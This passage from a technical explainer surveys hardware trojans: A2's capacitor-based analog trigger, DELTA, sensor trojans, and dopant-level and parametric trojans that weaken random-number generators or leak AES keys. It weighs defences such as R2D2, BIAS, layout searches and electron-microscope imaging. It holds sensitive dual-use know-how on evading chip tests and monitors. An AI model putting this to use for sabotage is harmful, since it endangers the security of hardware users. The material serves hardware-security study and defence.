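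But the guarantee extends only to the agreed properties. If the contract for the adder covers only what happens when "valid" is 1, the vendor can deliver the infected version with a sound proof. A contract could instead require a proof that no key data reaches the output, which would combine this approach with information-flow tracking. The vendor would also have to write a new proof whenever a design change invalidated the old one.

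### From the netlist to the chip

All of these proofs concern RTL or a netlist. If a foundry later adds gates, the proofs remain correct for the design files but no longer describe the chip. For this reason, *Design for Assurance*, by Hu and colleagues, excludes trojans that are already in a manufactured chip. The gap between proof and chip is wider for a change with no digital description, such as the analog trojan A2.

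Formal models can include some physics. Khalid and colleagues model each gate's delay and power draw as well as its logical function, and allow for small manufacturing differences between transistors. For a given circuit, their tool estimates how many gates a trojan could have without its leakage power being distinguishable from this variation. The owner can use this estimate to judge how sensitive a measurement could be, but someone still has to measure the chip. Another approach is to have the chip supply a proof of each output while it runs, so that the check applies to the manufactured chip.

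## How does an analog trojan stay outside digital verification?

Digital simulators, equivalence checkers and model checkers treat a wire's value as 0 or 1. On a real chip the wire has a voltage, and every change in it moves a little charge. In *A2* (2016), Yang, Hicks and colleagues at the University of Michigan described a trojan whose trigger counts events by collecting this charge. They put it in a processor, had a foundry make the chips, and used the trojan to give an ordinary program supervisor rights.

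The assumed attacker works at the foundry and has the finished layout, but cannot enlarge the chip or move its existing parts and does not know which tests the customer will run.

### Counting with charge

The trigger watches one wire that ordinary software seldom switches. It contains two capacitors, which are components that store charge. While the wire is at 0, the smaller capacitor, Cunit, fills to the supply voltage, VDD. When the wire rises to 1, the trigger cuts Cunit off from the supply and joins it to the larger capacitor, Cmain, and the two share their charge until their voltages are equal. Each switch of the wire (a rise to 1 and a return to 0) therefore moves one small portion of charge into Cmain. If Cmain was at voltage V₀ beforehand, its voltage goes up by

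ΔV = Cunit × (VDD − V₀) ÷ (Cunit + Cmain).

The steps get smaller as Cmain fills, because less charge flows between two capacitors whose voltages are already close. Suppose that VDD is 1 volt, Cmain is nine times as large as Cunit, and the payload acts at 0.5 volts. Each switch then closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1 volt. If no charge leaked away, the trigger would fire on the seventh switch:

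| Switches so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage on Cmain | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

But charge does leak, because transistors never turn off completely, and the trojan depends on this. Suppose Cunit is 1 femtofarad, Cmain is 9 femtofarads and the leakage current is 1 nanoampere, so Cmain loses about 0.11 volts every microsecond. If the wire switches once per microsecond, each 0.1-volt step drains away before the next one, so the voltage never builds up. If the wire switches 20 million times a second, Cmain loses less than 0.006 volts between switches, and the trigger fires on the eighth switch instead of the seventh. Once the switching stops, Cmain empties within about 5 microseconds.

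In *When Capacitors Attack* (2019), Guo, Zhu and colleagues derived the slowest switching rate that can fire such a trigger:

*f* > leakage current ÷ (Cunit × (VDD − threshold voltage)).

With the values above, the wire must switch at least 2 million times a second to trigger A2. Below that rate, it can switch for years without any effect. A digital counter that keeps its count will reach its target if the test is long enough, but a test of any length will trigger A2 only if it includes a fast enough burst on the right wire. A2 also has no flip-flops to hold a count, so Bomberman, which looks for timers made of flip-flops, cannot detect it.

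When the voltage on Cmain passes the threshold, a small detector circuit activates the payload. The payload is a gate on the line that sets or resets one flip-flop when the processor starts up, and it forces that flip-flop to the value the attacker wants. In A2, the flip-flop holds the privilege bit, which is 0 for an ordinary program and 1 for a supervisor. The trigger's wire signals a division by zero, which ordinary programs rarely perform and would have little reason to repeat many times in quick succession.

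Yang and colleagues also built a two-stage version that activates only when two triggers on different wires are charged at the same time. This makes accidental activation less likely, because the second capacitor has to fill before the first one drains.

### What the simulators leave out

Simulating the customer's own files cannot reveal a change made by the foundry. Even when a defender has the altered circuit, for example because a contractor added the trojan during placement and routing, A2's analog trigger makes the trojan hard to find by simulation. A trustworthy comparison of that layout with the netlist is much more likely to expose it, because the comparison should flag the extra cell.

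A digital simulator records only a logic value for each wire, so it cannot represent a capacitor charged to 0.41 volts. The simulated trigger is in the same state after six divisions by zero as after none. A model checker can explore every combination of flip-flop values, but it also does not represent the charge on Cmain.

A circuit simulator such as SPICE calculates the voltages and currents at each transistor in very short time steps. Yang and colleagues used one to design the trigger, but they considered it impractical to simulate a whole processor this way for thousands of clock cycles. They manufactured the chip partly because they had no other way to check that the complete attack worked.

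Mixed simulation offers a compromise. In *R2D2* (2018), Hou, He and colleagues used a commercial tool to simulate nearly all of a processor digitally and only the trojan at circuit level, and they could watch an A2-like trigger charge and fire. But the engineer has to tell the tool which cell to simulate at circuit level, and a defender who could do that would already have found the trojan.

### Ten chips and six temperatures

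Yang and colleagues put both versions of A2 in the OR1200, an open-source 32-bit processor, and made it in a 65-nanometre process. They tested ten chips at six temperatures from −25 to 100°C. Both versions changed their target bits on every chip at every temperature. (The two-stage version's target was an unused control bit, which made its effect easy to recognise.)

They also placed copies of the triggers outside the processor, where they could switch the input at a chosen rate and count how many switches it took to activate the trigger. The one-stage trigger used ordinary transistors as capacitors. The two-stage trigger used transistors with thicker insulation because they leak less. These transistors are normally found in a chip's input and output circuits.

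| Capacitor type | Switches per second | Switches needed, measured average | Switches needed, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 120 million | 7.4 | 7 |
| Ordinary | 34.3 million | 8.4 | 8 |
| Ordinary | 10.9 million | 11.6 | 10 |
| Thick insulation | 120 million | 12.6 | 14 |
| Thick insulation | 9.2 million | 11.6 | 13 |
| Thick insulation | 1.9 million | 13.5 | 12 |

At 10.9 million switches a second, the trigger did not fire in two of the ten chips with ordinary capacitors. Small manufacturing differences between chips change the leakage, which changes the minimum switching rate. The simulator predicted the number of switches needed to fire the trigger well, but it was less accurate about how long the trigger stayed active. For the thick-insulation version, it predicted 25 microseconds, while the chips showed about 5.

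Leakage increases steeply with temperature, so a hot chip generally needs faster switching than a cold one to trigger the trojan. An attacker could use this to make a trojan that fires only in the cold, which a customer testing chips at room temperature would be even less likely to set off. But the stricter the condition, the more chips there will be on which the trojan never works.

Yang and colleagues tested whether benign software would set off the trojan by running five of the 31 programs in MiBench, a benchmark suite for small processors. The five came from different classes of application and included a path-finding algorithm and a cryptographic hash. None activated either version of the trojan at any of the six temperatures. In a simulation of one benchmark, about 3 percent of the processor's wires hardly ever switched, so an attacker would have many to choose from.

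### How small is "one gate"?

The five benchmark programs drew between 16.6 and 23.7 milliwatts. In simulation, the trigger with ordinary capacitors draws at most about 0.5 microwatts, and the one with thick insulation about 5 nanowatts. Both figures assume that the wire switches at a quarter of the 240 MHz clock rate, the fastest rate the attack program could produce. Half a microwatt is 0.003 percent of the lowest benchmark figure and less than the ±3 microwatt variation in the power measurements. Yang and colleagues could not measure the trigger's power separately on the chip.

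The trigger adds a load to its wire, which slows the wire slightly. Yang and colleagues simulated the wire with and without the trigger and found an average extra delay of 1.2 picoseconds. That is 0.03 percent of a 4-nanosecond clock cycle, although the paper reports 0.33 percent.

The A2 paper compares its analog trojan with a digital one that does the same job using a counter. The digital version needed 91 cells and 382 square micrometres. The smallest earlier digital trojan for gaining supervisor rights needed 25 gates and 80 square micrometres, but its trigger was only two rare events long. The A2 trigger in the chip photograph measures 6.4 by 2 micrometres, or about 13 square micrometres. The paper describes the digital version as almost a hundred times larger than A2, which is about right by number of cells, but the ratio by area is closer to 30.

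The paper's claim of "as little as one gate" also needs some qualification. The trigger is a single custom-made cell, eight times as wide as the smallest NAND gate in the same process, and the payload needs another gate. *T-TER* (2019), by Trippel, Shin and colleagues including Hicks, counts A2 as two added cells. The two-stage version needs a second trigger and some logic to combine the two. Even so, the trigger takes up only 13 square micrometres, about 0.0006 percent of the 2.1-square-millimetre chip and far below the limit of 0.08 percent that the paper gives.

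### What the experiment left open

Yang and colleagues chose the processor and synthesised the chip themselves, so they knew what each wire did. A foundry receives only shapes without names. It would have to convert the layout back into a netlist, then find a wire that rarely switches but that software can control, and work out which of thousands of flip-flops holds the privilege bit. They argue that this is feasible because chip designers routinely use software that extracts a netlist from a layout, and they report identifying the privilege bit in a netlist without meaningful names. But they worked with the OR1200, whose complete design is public, and did not try this on an unfamiliar commercial chip or within a foundry's production schedule. They expect a more complex processor, such as an Intel or AMD chip, to have more suitable wires. They also expect a new difficulty, because several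 units can perform the same operation and a program may therefore be unable to keep one particular wire switching.

The claim that A2 evades known defences rests largely on argument. The paper explains why about ten published methods, including power fingerprinting and on-chip temperature sensors, should fail, but it does not report trying any of them on the chips. Its power measurements compare different programs on infected chips, whereas a fingerprinting method would compare an infected chip with a clean one. The measurements show that the trigger's power is very small relative to normal variation between programs, but a defender who ran the same program on both kinds of chip would not face that particular variation.

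Five benchmarks are also a small sample of the software a processor might run in its lifetime, and Yang and colleagues do not report a scan test. While a tester shifts patterns through a scan chain, each flip-flop on the chain can change at almost every clock pulse, so a wire that ordinary programs rarely switch might switch quickly for thousands of cycles. If the trigger were on such a wire, the test could charge the capacitor, and the forced privilege bit might show up as an error in the output pattern. An attacker would want to rule this out before choosing the wire. An ordinary software test, however, could easily miss an accidental activation, because most programs run the same way with or without supervisor rights.

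Yang and colleagues also doubted that filling the chip's empty space or splitting its manufacture between two foundries would be a practical defence. They recommended trusted circuits that monitor the running processor for behaviour its specification does not allow.

### R2D2 and the switching alarm

R2D2, a circuit by Hou and colleagues, also monitors a running chip, but it detects the cause of the attack instead of its effect. An A2 trigger needs unusually fast switching on a normally quiet wire. R2D2 counts the changes on such a wire, resets the count every 256 clock cycles, and interrupts the processor if the count reaches 64. Privileged software sets both numbers, so a foundry cannot learn them from the layout.

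The researchers tested R2D2 on their own ARM-compatible processor, running at 150 MHz, with an A2-like trojan connected to an otherwise unused status bit. In simulation, the trojan fired 9 microseconds, or 180 switches, after the bit began switching at 20 MHz. With R2D2 on, the alarm came first and the trojan did not fire. They then had the processor made in a 130-nanometre process and report that both the trojan and R2D2 worked, though the results they show are from simulation.

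The alarm came before the trojan fired because this trojan was slow to trigger. The triggers on the Michigan chips needed only 7 to 14 switches, or at most 28 changes if R2D2 counts rises and falls separately, so they would have fired before the count reached 64. A lower threshold could catch them but would cause false alarms on busier wires. When Hou and colleagues ran a speech-recognition program, three of the processor's status flags each changed at a rate of up to 5 percent. If that means 5 percent of clock cycles, a window would contain up to 13 changes on average, and many windows would contain more. The wire that R2D2 guarded in the experiment had no normal function, so the experiment does not show how often false alarms would occur on wires that do.

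R2D2's monitor for one wire uses about 82 gates and occupies 2,225 square micrometres, which is 0.004 percent of the chip but 14 times the area of the trojan. In the OR1200, 3 percent of the wires are quiet enough for an attacker to use. At that rate, a processor with 100,000 wires would have 3,000 such wires, and monitoring each one separately would take about 246,000 gates, more than the processor itself has. Sharing parts between monitors could reduce that number. In practice the designer has to guess which wires an attacker would choose, but in the experiment the same people placed both the trojan and the monitor.

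### Searching a layout for capacitors

Another approach is to look for the trigger's structure before manufacture. Guo and colleagues wrote a program that searches a netlist of individual transistors for capacitors above a certain size, connected to switches in a way that lets charge build up. It then traces backwards from the switches and reports a possible trojan if it reaches a register that software can write to. In a small microcontroller with several variants of the A2 trigger, the program found all the trojans in 5.8 seconds and flagged no harmless capacitors.

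Guo and colleagues based the search on one arrangement of two capacitors and two switches. They ruled out three others as harmless because, by their analysis, these could only lose charge. Later in 2019, Bidmeshki, Subramani and Makris showed in simulation that this was a mistake, in *Revisiting Capacitor-Based Trojan Design*. In one of the three, a weak connection to the supply keeps Cmain full, and some charge is removed each time the wire toggles. The trigger fires when the voltage falls too low. Another arrangement, with the two capacitors in series, also worked.

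Bidmeshki and colleagues simulated five alternatives to A2's trigger in a 15-nanometre process. They concluded from the search program's assumptions that it would miss all five. Three use arrangements it does not look for, and the other two split Cmain into pieces that can each be smaller than the program's size limit.

They thought R2D2 would detect most of the five. The exception might be a trigger connected to several wires that switch in turn, since an attacker could perhaps keep the count on each wire below the alarm threshold. Their simulated example does not demonstrate this, because it needed a switching rate of 85.5 MHz, compared with 26.3 MHz for the original design.

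Information-flow tracking can also work on transistors. VeriCoq-IFT, which Bidmeshki and Makris helped develop, follows labels from the digital part of a chip through capacitors and back. Bidmeshki and colleagues say it can find capacitor-based trojans of this kind if an engineer labels the right signals. It does not depend on recognising a particular arrangement, but as a result it produces false positives. Guo and colleagues describe it flagging a circuit that, by their analysis, cannot carry a signal.

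Both tools need a description of every transistor, which an owner can extract from the final layout, so they can help against a contractor who altered the layout before returning it. If the foundry alters it afterwards, the owner has to reconstruct the circuit from the chip before using the tools.

### DELTA, a trigger without fast switching

R2D2 relies on the attacker's chosen wire switching quickly. *DELTA* (Gupta, Desai and colleagues, 2022) removed that requirement by taking the switching from the chip's own clock. A small circuit in the trigger produces a short pulse at each clock tick, but only while the chosen wire is at 1. Each pulse adds charge to a capacitor, as in A2. The attacker's program only has to hold the wire at 1 for long enough, just under 400 nanoseconds (40 clock cycles) in one simulated version.

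R2D2 would count only one change on that wire. Gupta and colleagues did not simulate R2D2 against their trigger, but the argument is convincing here without an experiment because no usable alarm threshold could be as low as one change.

They did simulate a different defence, BIAS, which Deng, Wang and Guo proposed in 2020. BIAS is designed to set off analog trojans during factory testing. Built-in oscillators make a suspicious wire switch at 200, 1,000 and 2,000 MHz, alternating with normal operation, and the tester checks whether the processor's outputs and internal states are still correct. This should fire an ordinary A2 trigger.

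One version of DELTA, for a fast process with high leakage, fired in five of six BIAS tests when it used the same clock as the test controller. The other, for a low-leakage process, fired in none. It has an extra transistor that empties the capacitor as soon as the wire returns to 0, so charge cannot carry over from one period of oscillation to the next. Gupta and colleagues say the first version could have this transistor too. When the trojan used the delayed copy of the clock that the controller supplies to the rest of the chip, BIAS missed both versions.

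The two versions of DELTA have 29 and 32 transistors, compared with 7 or 11 for A2's trigger, depending on the detector. They delay the clock by less than 1 picosecond and the chosen wire by up to 7 picoseconds. The paper's abstract gives a power figure of 1 microwatt, but its conclusion gives 17 microwatts for the high-leakage version and 2 microwatts for the other. All the results come from simulations of a 16-nanometre process, so it is unknown how reliably the trigger would work on real chips, where leakage varies.

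DELTA's condition is also easier for harmless software to meet. Many control signals stay at 1 for 40 cycles in normal use, while few quiet wires suddenly switch millions of times a second. Gupta and colleagues say that an attacker can use any wire that does not stay at 1 for long during routine operation. They did not run benchmark programs to find out how many wires qualify, or whether a factory test would hold them at 1.

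### Triggers that need no program

Unlike A2 and DELTA, other analog triggers do not need someone to run a program on the chip. *Large Delay Analog Trojans*, published in 2021, describes a trojan that uses a steady leakage current to charge a capacitor. Gupta and colleagues report that an amplifying effect makes the capacitor behave as if it were much larger, so it can take longer to charge than any factory test lasts. The trojan is an analog equivalent of the digital timer, with no flip-flops and no input for a tester to control.

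A trojan can sense analog conditions using only digital parts. Hicks's project summary *Designing and Defending Novel Ultra-stealthy and Controllable Design-time Analog-domain Hardware Trojans* describes trojans that monitor the frequency of a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose output flips continually between 0 and 1. The frequency changes with physical conditions such as temperature and supply voltage, and a digital circuit can record the normal value and respond when it shifts. Someone could therefore add such a trojan at the design stage, where A2 would be hard to describe. A digital simulation would include all of the trojan's gates, but not the frequency drift unless an engineer had modelled it.

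In *SenTrojan* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues moved the trigger outside the electronics. They modified sensors so that light, sound, ultrasound or radio interference with particular characteristics would make them fail or give false readings. They point out that A2's trigger, although analog, still responds to digital events that software causes. A sensor trojan lets an attacker act from a distance without access to the victim's computer.

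Some of their trojans add a small circuit that checks the incoming signal's frequency or strength. Some of these circuits also require the signal to last, usually for four seconds, so that a brief factory test would not set off the trojan. Other trojans add almost no parts and instead use a slightly altered amplifier that turns a signal outside the sensor's normal range into a false reading. An inspector might mistake the alteration for an ordinary manufacturing flaw or a cheaper component.

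Wang and colleagues tested 14 sensors, with 50 attempts to trigger each trojan. Success rates ranged from 82 to 100 percent, and the trojans with a checking circuit never triggered accidentally in the tests. Before activation, the sensors' readings were on average within about 2 percent of an unmodified sensor's, which is inside the error many datasheets allow. With one trojan, an attacker could disable a microphone from 5.1 metres away, compared with 0.5 metres for the same kind of attack on an unmodified one.

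However, these trojans were circuits on boards built around purchased sensors, and the smallest measured about 6 by 2 millimetres. That is much larger than a hidden cell on a chip, and an inspector with a photograph of the correct board could notice it. The trojans also changed some sensors' power consumption, in one case by 16.5 percent.

### Chips without a list of states

Even untampered sensors and radios contain analog circuits, which are harder to verify than a processor. A digital block has a finite number of states, so engineers can measure what fraction of a chosen list of cases their tests cover. *Analog Pin Directionality as an Exfiltration Attack Surface in Mixed-Signal ICs* (2026) points out that analog signals vary continuously and that comparable measures of complete coverage are much less practical. Engineers normally check that properties such as gain, bandwidth, noise and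 offset meet the datasheet. A small change to a transistor's shape or operating current can leak information from the chip while all of these properties stay within their limits.

An inspector who finds an A2 trigger's capacitor in a digital processor has reason to question it, but capacitors are common in analog circuits. Runtime monitors like R2D2 also transfer poorly to analog circuits because they count rapid switching, which an analog trigger may not need. *LATENT* (2025), which uses a language model to insert trojans in analog netlists so that researchers can test defences, describes triggers that respond when an input crosses a certain voltage.

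*SPICED* (2024) uses a language model to search an analog circuit's netlist for signs of trojans, including A2-like triggers, and to locate the components involved.

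## Can a trojan work without any added circuit?

A2 is tiny, but an inspector could in principle find its added cell by comparing the chip with its layout. A foundry can avoid adding a cell by changing only transistors already in the design. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) presents two trojans of this kind. One makes a random-number generator predictable, and the other makes an encryption circuit leak its key.

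### How doping can fix a gate's output

Pure silicon conducts electricity poorly, so a foundry adds small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to selected areas. Some dopants supply extra electrons, which makes the silicon n-type. Others create gaps that electrons can move into, which makes it p-type. Current flows easily in only one direction across a boundary between the two types, and transistors depend on these boundaries.

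An inverter, the simplest logic gate, has two transistors. One connects the output to the supply voltage when the input is 0, and the other connects it to ground when the input is 1. The first transistor has two p-type regions inside a larger n-type area, or well, which is always connected to the supply. Normally the boundary around each p-type region stops current from flowing through the well to the output. If the foundry makes these regions n-type instead, the boundary disappears and the supply reaches the output whatever the input is. A similar change cuts the other transistor off from ground, so the inverter always outputs 1.

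The trojan changes only the doping. The metal wires, the wells, the polysilicon (which forms the transistors' control electrodes) and the active area (the part of the silicon surface where the foundry forms transistors) look the same as before. Chip companies already use a very similar technique to hide their designs from anyone trying to copy them, so the trojan is clearly practical to manufacture. A foundry can also dope only part of the active area, which weakens a transistor without disabling it.

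However, a gate that always outputs 1 has a stuck-at fault, which factory tests look for. An attacker therefore has to find a place that those tests do not reach, as Becker and colleagues did in the random-number generator, or make a change that leaves every logic value correct, as they did in the encryption circuit.

### A random-number generator with 32 unknown bits

Intel's Ivy Bridge processors contain a random-number generator that programs can use to make cryptographic keys. A physical noise source supplies unpredictable bits, and a digital part turns them into 128-bit random numbers. Two 128-bit registers, *K* and *c*, hold the generator's secret state. For each output *r*, the generator adds 1 to *c* and encrypts the result with AES, using *K* as the key:

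*r* = AES(*K*, *c*).

It then uses two more encryptions to change *K* and *c*, and regularly mixes in new bits from the noise source.

Becker and colleagues worked from published descriptions of this design and did not alter an Intel chip. Their trojan fixes all 128 bits of *K* and all but *n* bits of *c*, so an attacker who knows the fixed values has only *n* bits to guess. With *n* = 32, the generator can produce about 4.3 billion different numbers instead of 3.4 × 10³⁸. If a program uses one of these numbers as an encryption key, the attacker can try all of them on an intercepted message, which would take an ordinary computer minutes. The trojan changes four of the 32 transistors in each affected flip-flop, or 896 transistors when *n* = 32.

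With *n* = 32, the generator's output passed every test in NIST's standard suite for random numbers. These tests look for statistical patterns, such as too many ones or sequences that recur too often. AES removes these patterns even if its inputs differ in only a few bits. If someone encrypted the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a published key, the results would look random although anyone could calculate them in advance. A secure generator's output must be unpredictable even to an attacker who knows how the generator works, and statistical tests cannot establish this.

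A simple test could detect this particular trojan, though, by looking for repeated 128-bit numbers. If the generator picks at random from 2³² possible numbers, the first repeat should come after about 82,000 outputs, or 1.3 megabytes of data. A sound generator would practically never repeat a number. The attacker could delay the first repeat to about 5 billion outputs by choosing *n* = 64, but would then have 2⁶⁴ possibilities to search.

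### A self-test with a known answer

A tester with scan access to the generator's flip-flops would quickly notice that some of them never change. But Intel left scan chains and JTAG out of the generator because they could undermine its security, and relied instead on a built-in self-test that runs whenever the processor starts. The self-test replaces the noise source with a fixed stream of bits and runs the generator. It then reduces the last four outputs (512 bits) to a 32-bit checksum and compares it with a stored value.

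The foundry knows both the fixed stream and the correct checksum, so it can simulate the generator with different fixed values for *K* and *c* until the checksum matches. Each attempt has a 1 in 2³² chance of success, so the search takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average (Becker and colleagues give half that number). With *n* = 32, about 2¹⁹² of the 2²²⁴ possible sets of fixed values should pass.

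The self-test would still detect ordinary defects in an infected generator. Becker and colleagues point out that a foundry could disable the error signal instead, but a test that never rejected a chip might raise suspicion.

Nicholas Weaver, commenting on Schneier's *Surreptitiously Tampering with Computer Chips* (2013), wrote that reading the generator's whole output through JTAG would have defeated this attack. Schneier had no evidence that anyone had altered Intel's generator, but he thought the possibility was a reason not to use its output directly.

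In *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues propose choosing the test inputs only after manufacture. In one version, the owner programs the finished chip with a key that determines the inputs and with the correct checksum, which is found by simulating the clean design. In the other, a remote server sends each device new inputs and checks the answer. A foundry that had already fixed the register bits would have about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing each new test. Both methods still rely on the self-test circuitry, which the foundry makes and could alter.

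### Correct results that reveal the key

Becker and colleagues' second trojan changes no logic value. It targets the S-box, the byte-substitution part of an AES circuit. A circuit's power use normally varies with the data it processes, and attackers can measure this variation to work out a key. The S-box used a design style meant to prevent such attacks. It computes every signal together with its opposite, and a random "mask" bit determines which wire carries which.

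The trojan alters the doping in one AND gate of the S-box. When the first input is 1 and the second is 0, current can flow directly from the supply to ground. The altered path to the supply is weak, so the voltage inside the gate stays close to its correct value and the output is right. But in simulation, Becker and colleagues found that the gate uses much more energy. The figures in the table are in femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule).

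| Inputs | Clean gate, mask 0 | Infected gate, mask 0 | Clean gate, mask 1 | Infected gate, mask 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 65.6 | 63.4 | 61.3 | 59.3 |
| 0, 1 | 66.9 | 63.8 | 65.3 | 62.5 |
| 1, 0 | **68.5** | **121.5** | **66.7** | **119.9** |
| 1, 1 | 63.2 | 61.6 | 64.4 | 62.6 |

The energy rises by nearly 80 percent whichever value the mask has, so the mask no longer hides the data. To find the key, the attacker guesses part of it and predicts which encryptions will put the gate in its high-energy state. If the guess is right, the prediction will match the measured power. In a simulation of the whole S-box, the correlation for the right guess was 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. The simulation contained no noise from measurement or from the rest of a chip, so a real attack would be harder. However, the extra current continues after most of the switching has stopped, which makes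 it easier to measure.

This trojan cannot cause a functional test to fail, because every output is correct. The infected gate also met its timing requirements and was slightly faster than the clean one in most cases.

A laboratory that certifies encryption chips would also try to extract the key from the chip's power use. Becker and colleagues tried three common attacks of this kind. One found the key at one moment in the cycle, but it worked equally well on the clean S-box, which already had a small weakness. The other two failed on the infected S-box. This result depended on the trojan's location, because they had deliberately chosen a gate whose leakage these attacks would not pick up. They acknowledge that a different analysis might detect the trojan.

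### What an electron microscope shows

*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope can reveal changes in doping. A year earlier, Becker and colleagues had believed that inspectors could not reliably see such changes, especially in a chip with millions of transistors. Sugawara's team used a test chip made in a 180-nanometre process. It contained ten versions of a cell whose function depended only on doping, with ten copies of each. They polished the chip down to the contact layer, where small metal plugs connect the transistors to the wiring above.

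Under suitable settings, the microscope's beam knocks more electrons out of the surface than it delivers, leaving the surface positively charged. A contact on a large conducting region quickly receives replacement electrons and looks bright. A contact on a small, isolated region stays positive and pulls some of the escaping electrons back, so it looks dark. The size of the conducting region depends on the doping under the contact and the type of well around it. Each of the four combinations of doping and well had a different brightness.

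Inspection takes more work because the inspector has to photograph an additional layer in fine detail. Telling all four combinations apart required four times the magnification, so each image covered a sixteenth of the area. Sugawara and colleagues therefore estimate that the contact layer needs up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer. They calculate that an AES circuit of about 15,000 gates would need 77 images at the lower magnification, which implies up to 1,232 at the higher one.

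Some dopant trojans may be detectable at the lower magnification. In Sugawara and colleagues' images at that magnification, p-type contacts in n-type wells looked white, while the other three combinations of contact and well looked black. The inverter trojan makes such p-type contacts n-type, so they should look black instead of white.

The researchers knew what their chip contained and where to look, so this was not a blind search for a trojan. Dubrova and colleagues cite the result but still consider detection extremely difficult in practice for large, modern designs. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) describes the method as slow for chips with millions of transistors. But the method is not limited to old processes, since ASM International (2025), a society for materials specialists, describes using it on 10-nanometre chips to examine the doping of n-type wells from the back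 of the chip.

Sugawara and colleagues' result also means that an owner can still establish a golden reference by taking sample chips apart, even if the suspected change is only in the doping. But Weaver pointed out that an attacker would need to replace only two masks and could infect a small batch, which the samples might miss.

Better imaging also has a drawback for honest designers who use doping to hide circuits from copiers, because it can expose those circuits as well as trojans. Sugawara and colleagues left open whether a technique could satisfy both these designers and trojan hunters.

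### Faults that appear when the voltage drops

A foundry can also change the amount of doping instead of its type, which makes a transistor weaker or slower. Engineers call this a parametric trojan. In *Parametric Trojans for Fault-Injection Attacks on Cryptographic Hardware* (2014), Kumar, Jovanovic and colleagues weakened a few gates in a circuit for the cipher PRINCE. The circuit worked correctly at the normal supply voltage, but when the voltage dropped, the weakened gates failed first.

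An attacker can use such failures to find a key by encrypting the same message twice, once correctly and once with a fault. If the fault occurs at the right point in the calculation, the difference between the two results rules out many possible keys. The trojan makes faults usually occur at that point, so the attacker does not need the precise laser or voltage pulse that such attacks often require. In circuit simulations, four or five suitable faults were enough to recover the key.

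The chance of a suitable fault was about 1 in 100,000 when the voltage fell by 10 percent, and 1 in 1,000 when it fell by 20 percent. If these are chances per encryption, five faults would take about 500,000 encryptions at the smaller drop and 5,000 at the larger one. A tester who lowered the voltage might see an occasional error, but Kumar and colleagues argue that it would look like an ordinary low-voltage failure. They also argue that a low-voltage alarm would be of little use, because supply noise routinely causes drops of this size.

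Kumar and colleagues' trojan comes in two forms. One reduces the doped area and needs only a change to an existing mask. The other reduces the dopant concentration, which requires an extra mask and two extra manufacturing steps, so more people at the foundry might notice. The researchers think both would be nearly impossible to see in a finished chip. Sugawara and colleagues' experiment does not settle this, because it distinguished types of doping rather than amounts.

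### Leaks at the wrong speed or temperature

*Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations* (Ghandali, Moos and colleagues, 2019) tested a parametric trojan on real chips. The target, a circuit for the cipher PRESENT, splits each secret value into three random shares, so that no part of the circuit handles all three. For full protection, the designers had to add the same term to two parts of the circuit. The two copies cancel when the shares are recombined, so they affect the power leakage but not the result.

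The trojan slows both copies of this term by the same amount. If the clock runs fast enough, neither copy arrives in time. The final result is still correct, because the copies would have cancelled anyway, but the protection is gone.

| Clock speed | Encryption | Protection against power attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Correct | Works |
| Above the specified maximum | Unreliable | Not usable by the attacker |
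| Higher still | Correct | Fails |
| Too fast for the whole circuit | Wrong | Not usable by the attacker |

Measurements on chips made in 90- and 65-nanometre processes confirmed that the circuit was protected in normal use and leaked when the trojan was active. A laboratory that tested only within the specified range would conclude that the chip was secure. Lowering the supply voltage can have the same effect as raising the clock speed.

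However, these chips contained added parts. The clean circuit could run at gigahertz speeds, so triggering a trojan made only by subtle changes to transistors would have required a faster clock than the available input circuits could deliver. Ghandali and colleagues therefore added a few cells, taking up less than half a percent of the cipher's area. They say other designs would need no added cells.

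Temperature can also trigger a trojan. Ghandali's *Stealthy parametric hardware Trojans in VLSI Circuits* (2019) describes a random-number generator that works correctly under normal conditions but becomes predictable at a particular high temperature.

### Early ageing

Transistors slow down with use, and a foundry can make this happen sooner by changing how it makes them. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) lists the doping dose, the thickness of the insulating oxide and the voltage at which a transistor turns on (its threshold voltage) as possible targets. The chip can pass every factory test because it is still new. Tests that age sample chips with heat and high voltage should have a better chance of exposing the change, if the samples come from the affected batch.

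Becker and colleagues consider ageing trojans of limited use. The attacker cannot predict exactly when a chip will fail, and the failure usually just stops the chip from working. Such a trojan might suit someone who wants an opponent's equipment to become unreliable over several years, but not someone who needs to disable it on a particular day or steal a key.

### Fewer parts, simpler triggers

Changes to existing transistors can hold parts of a circuit at a constant value, weaken them or slow them, but they leave little room for a complex trigger. A foundry cannot add a counter or a password check this way. A2 does add a visible cell, which gives it a trigger that software can control. Becker and colleagues' two trojans have no trigger and are always active. Kumar's and Ghandali's trojans need a physical condition to trigger them, so someone has to control the chip's voltage, clock or temperature.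 Kumar and colleagues assume two cooperating attackers, one at the foundry and one who later uses the chip.

A trojan with no added circuit can sometimes have a trigger that depends on data. Ghandali and colleagues describe an earlier trojan that slows the gates along a rarely used path through a multiplier, so that the multiplier gives wrong answers for a very small number of input combinations. But the attacker has to find a suitable path in the existing circuit. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) is about replacing standard cells with look-alikes, another way to change a circuit without adding to it.

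The always-active random-number trojan is the most convenient for a distant attacker, who only needs to intercept something encrypted with one of its keys, but it also requires the most preparation. The foundry has to identify the right registers in an unlabelled layout and learn exactly how the self-test works. Becker and colleagues think acquiring this knowledge, rather than changing the doping, would probably be the main obstacle in practice.

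## Can measuring or imaging finished chips reveal a trojan?

Even a dormant trojan's gates draw a little current, slow the signals on the wires they connect to and take up space on the silicon. An owner who suspects the foundry can therefore look for a trojan without guessing its trigger, either by measuring the chips or by opening some of them and photographing the inside. Measurement leaves a chip usable, so the owner can check a whole batch, but the effects of a small trojan are hard to distinguish from the normal differences between chips. Imaging destroys the chip but can reveal a single changed gate.

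### Fingerprinting a batch by its power use

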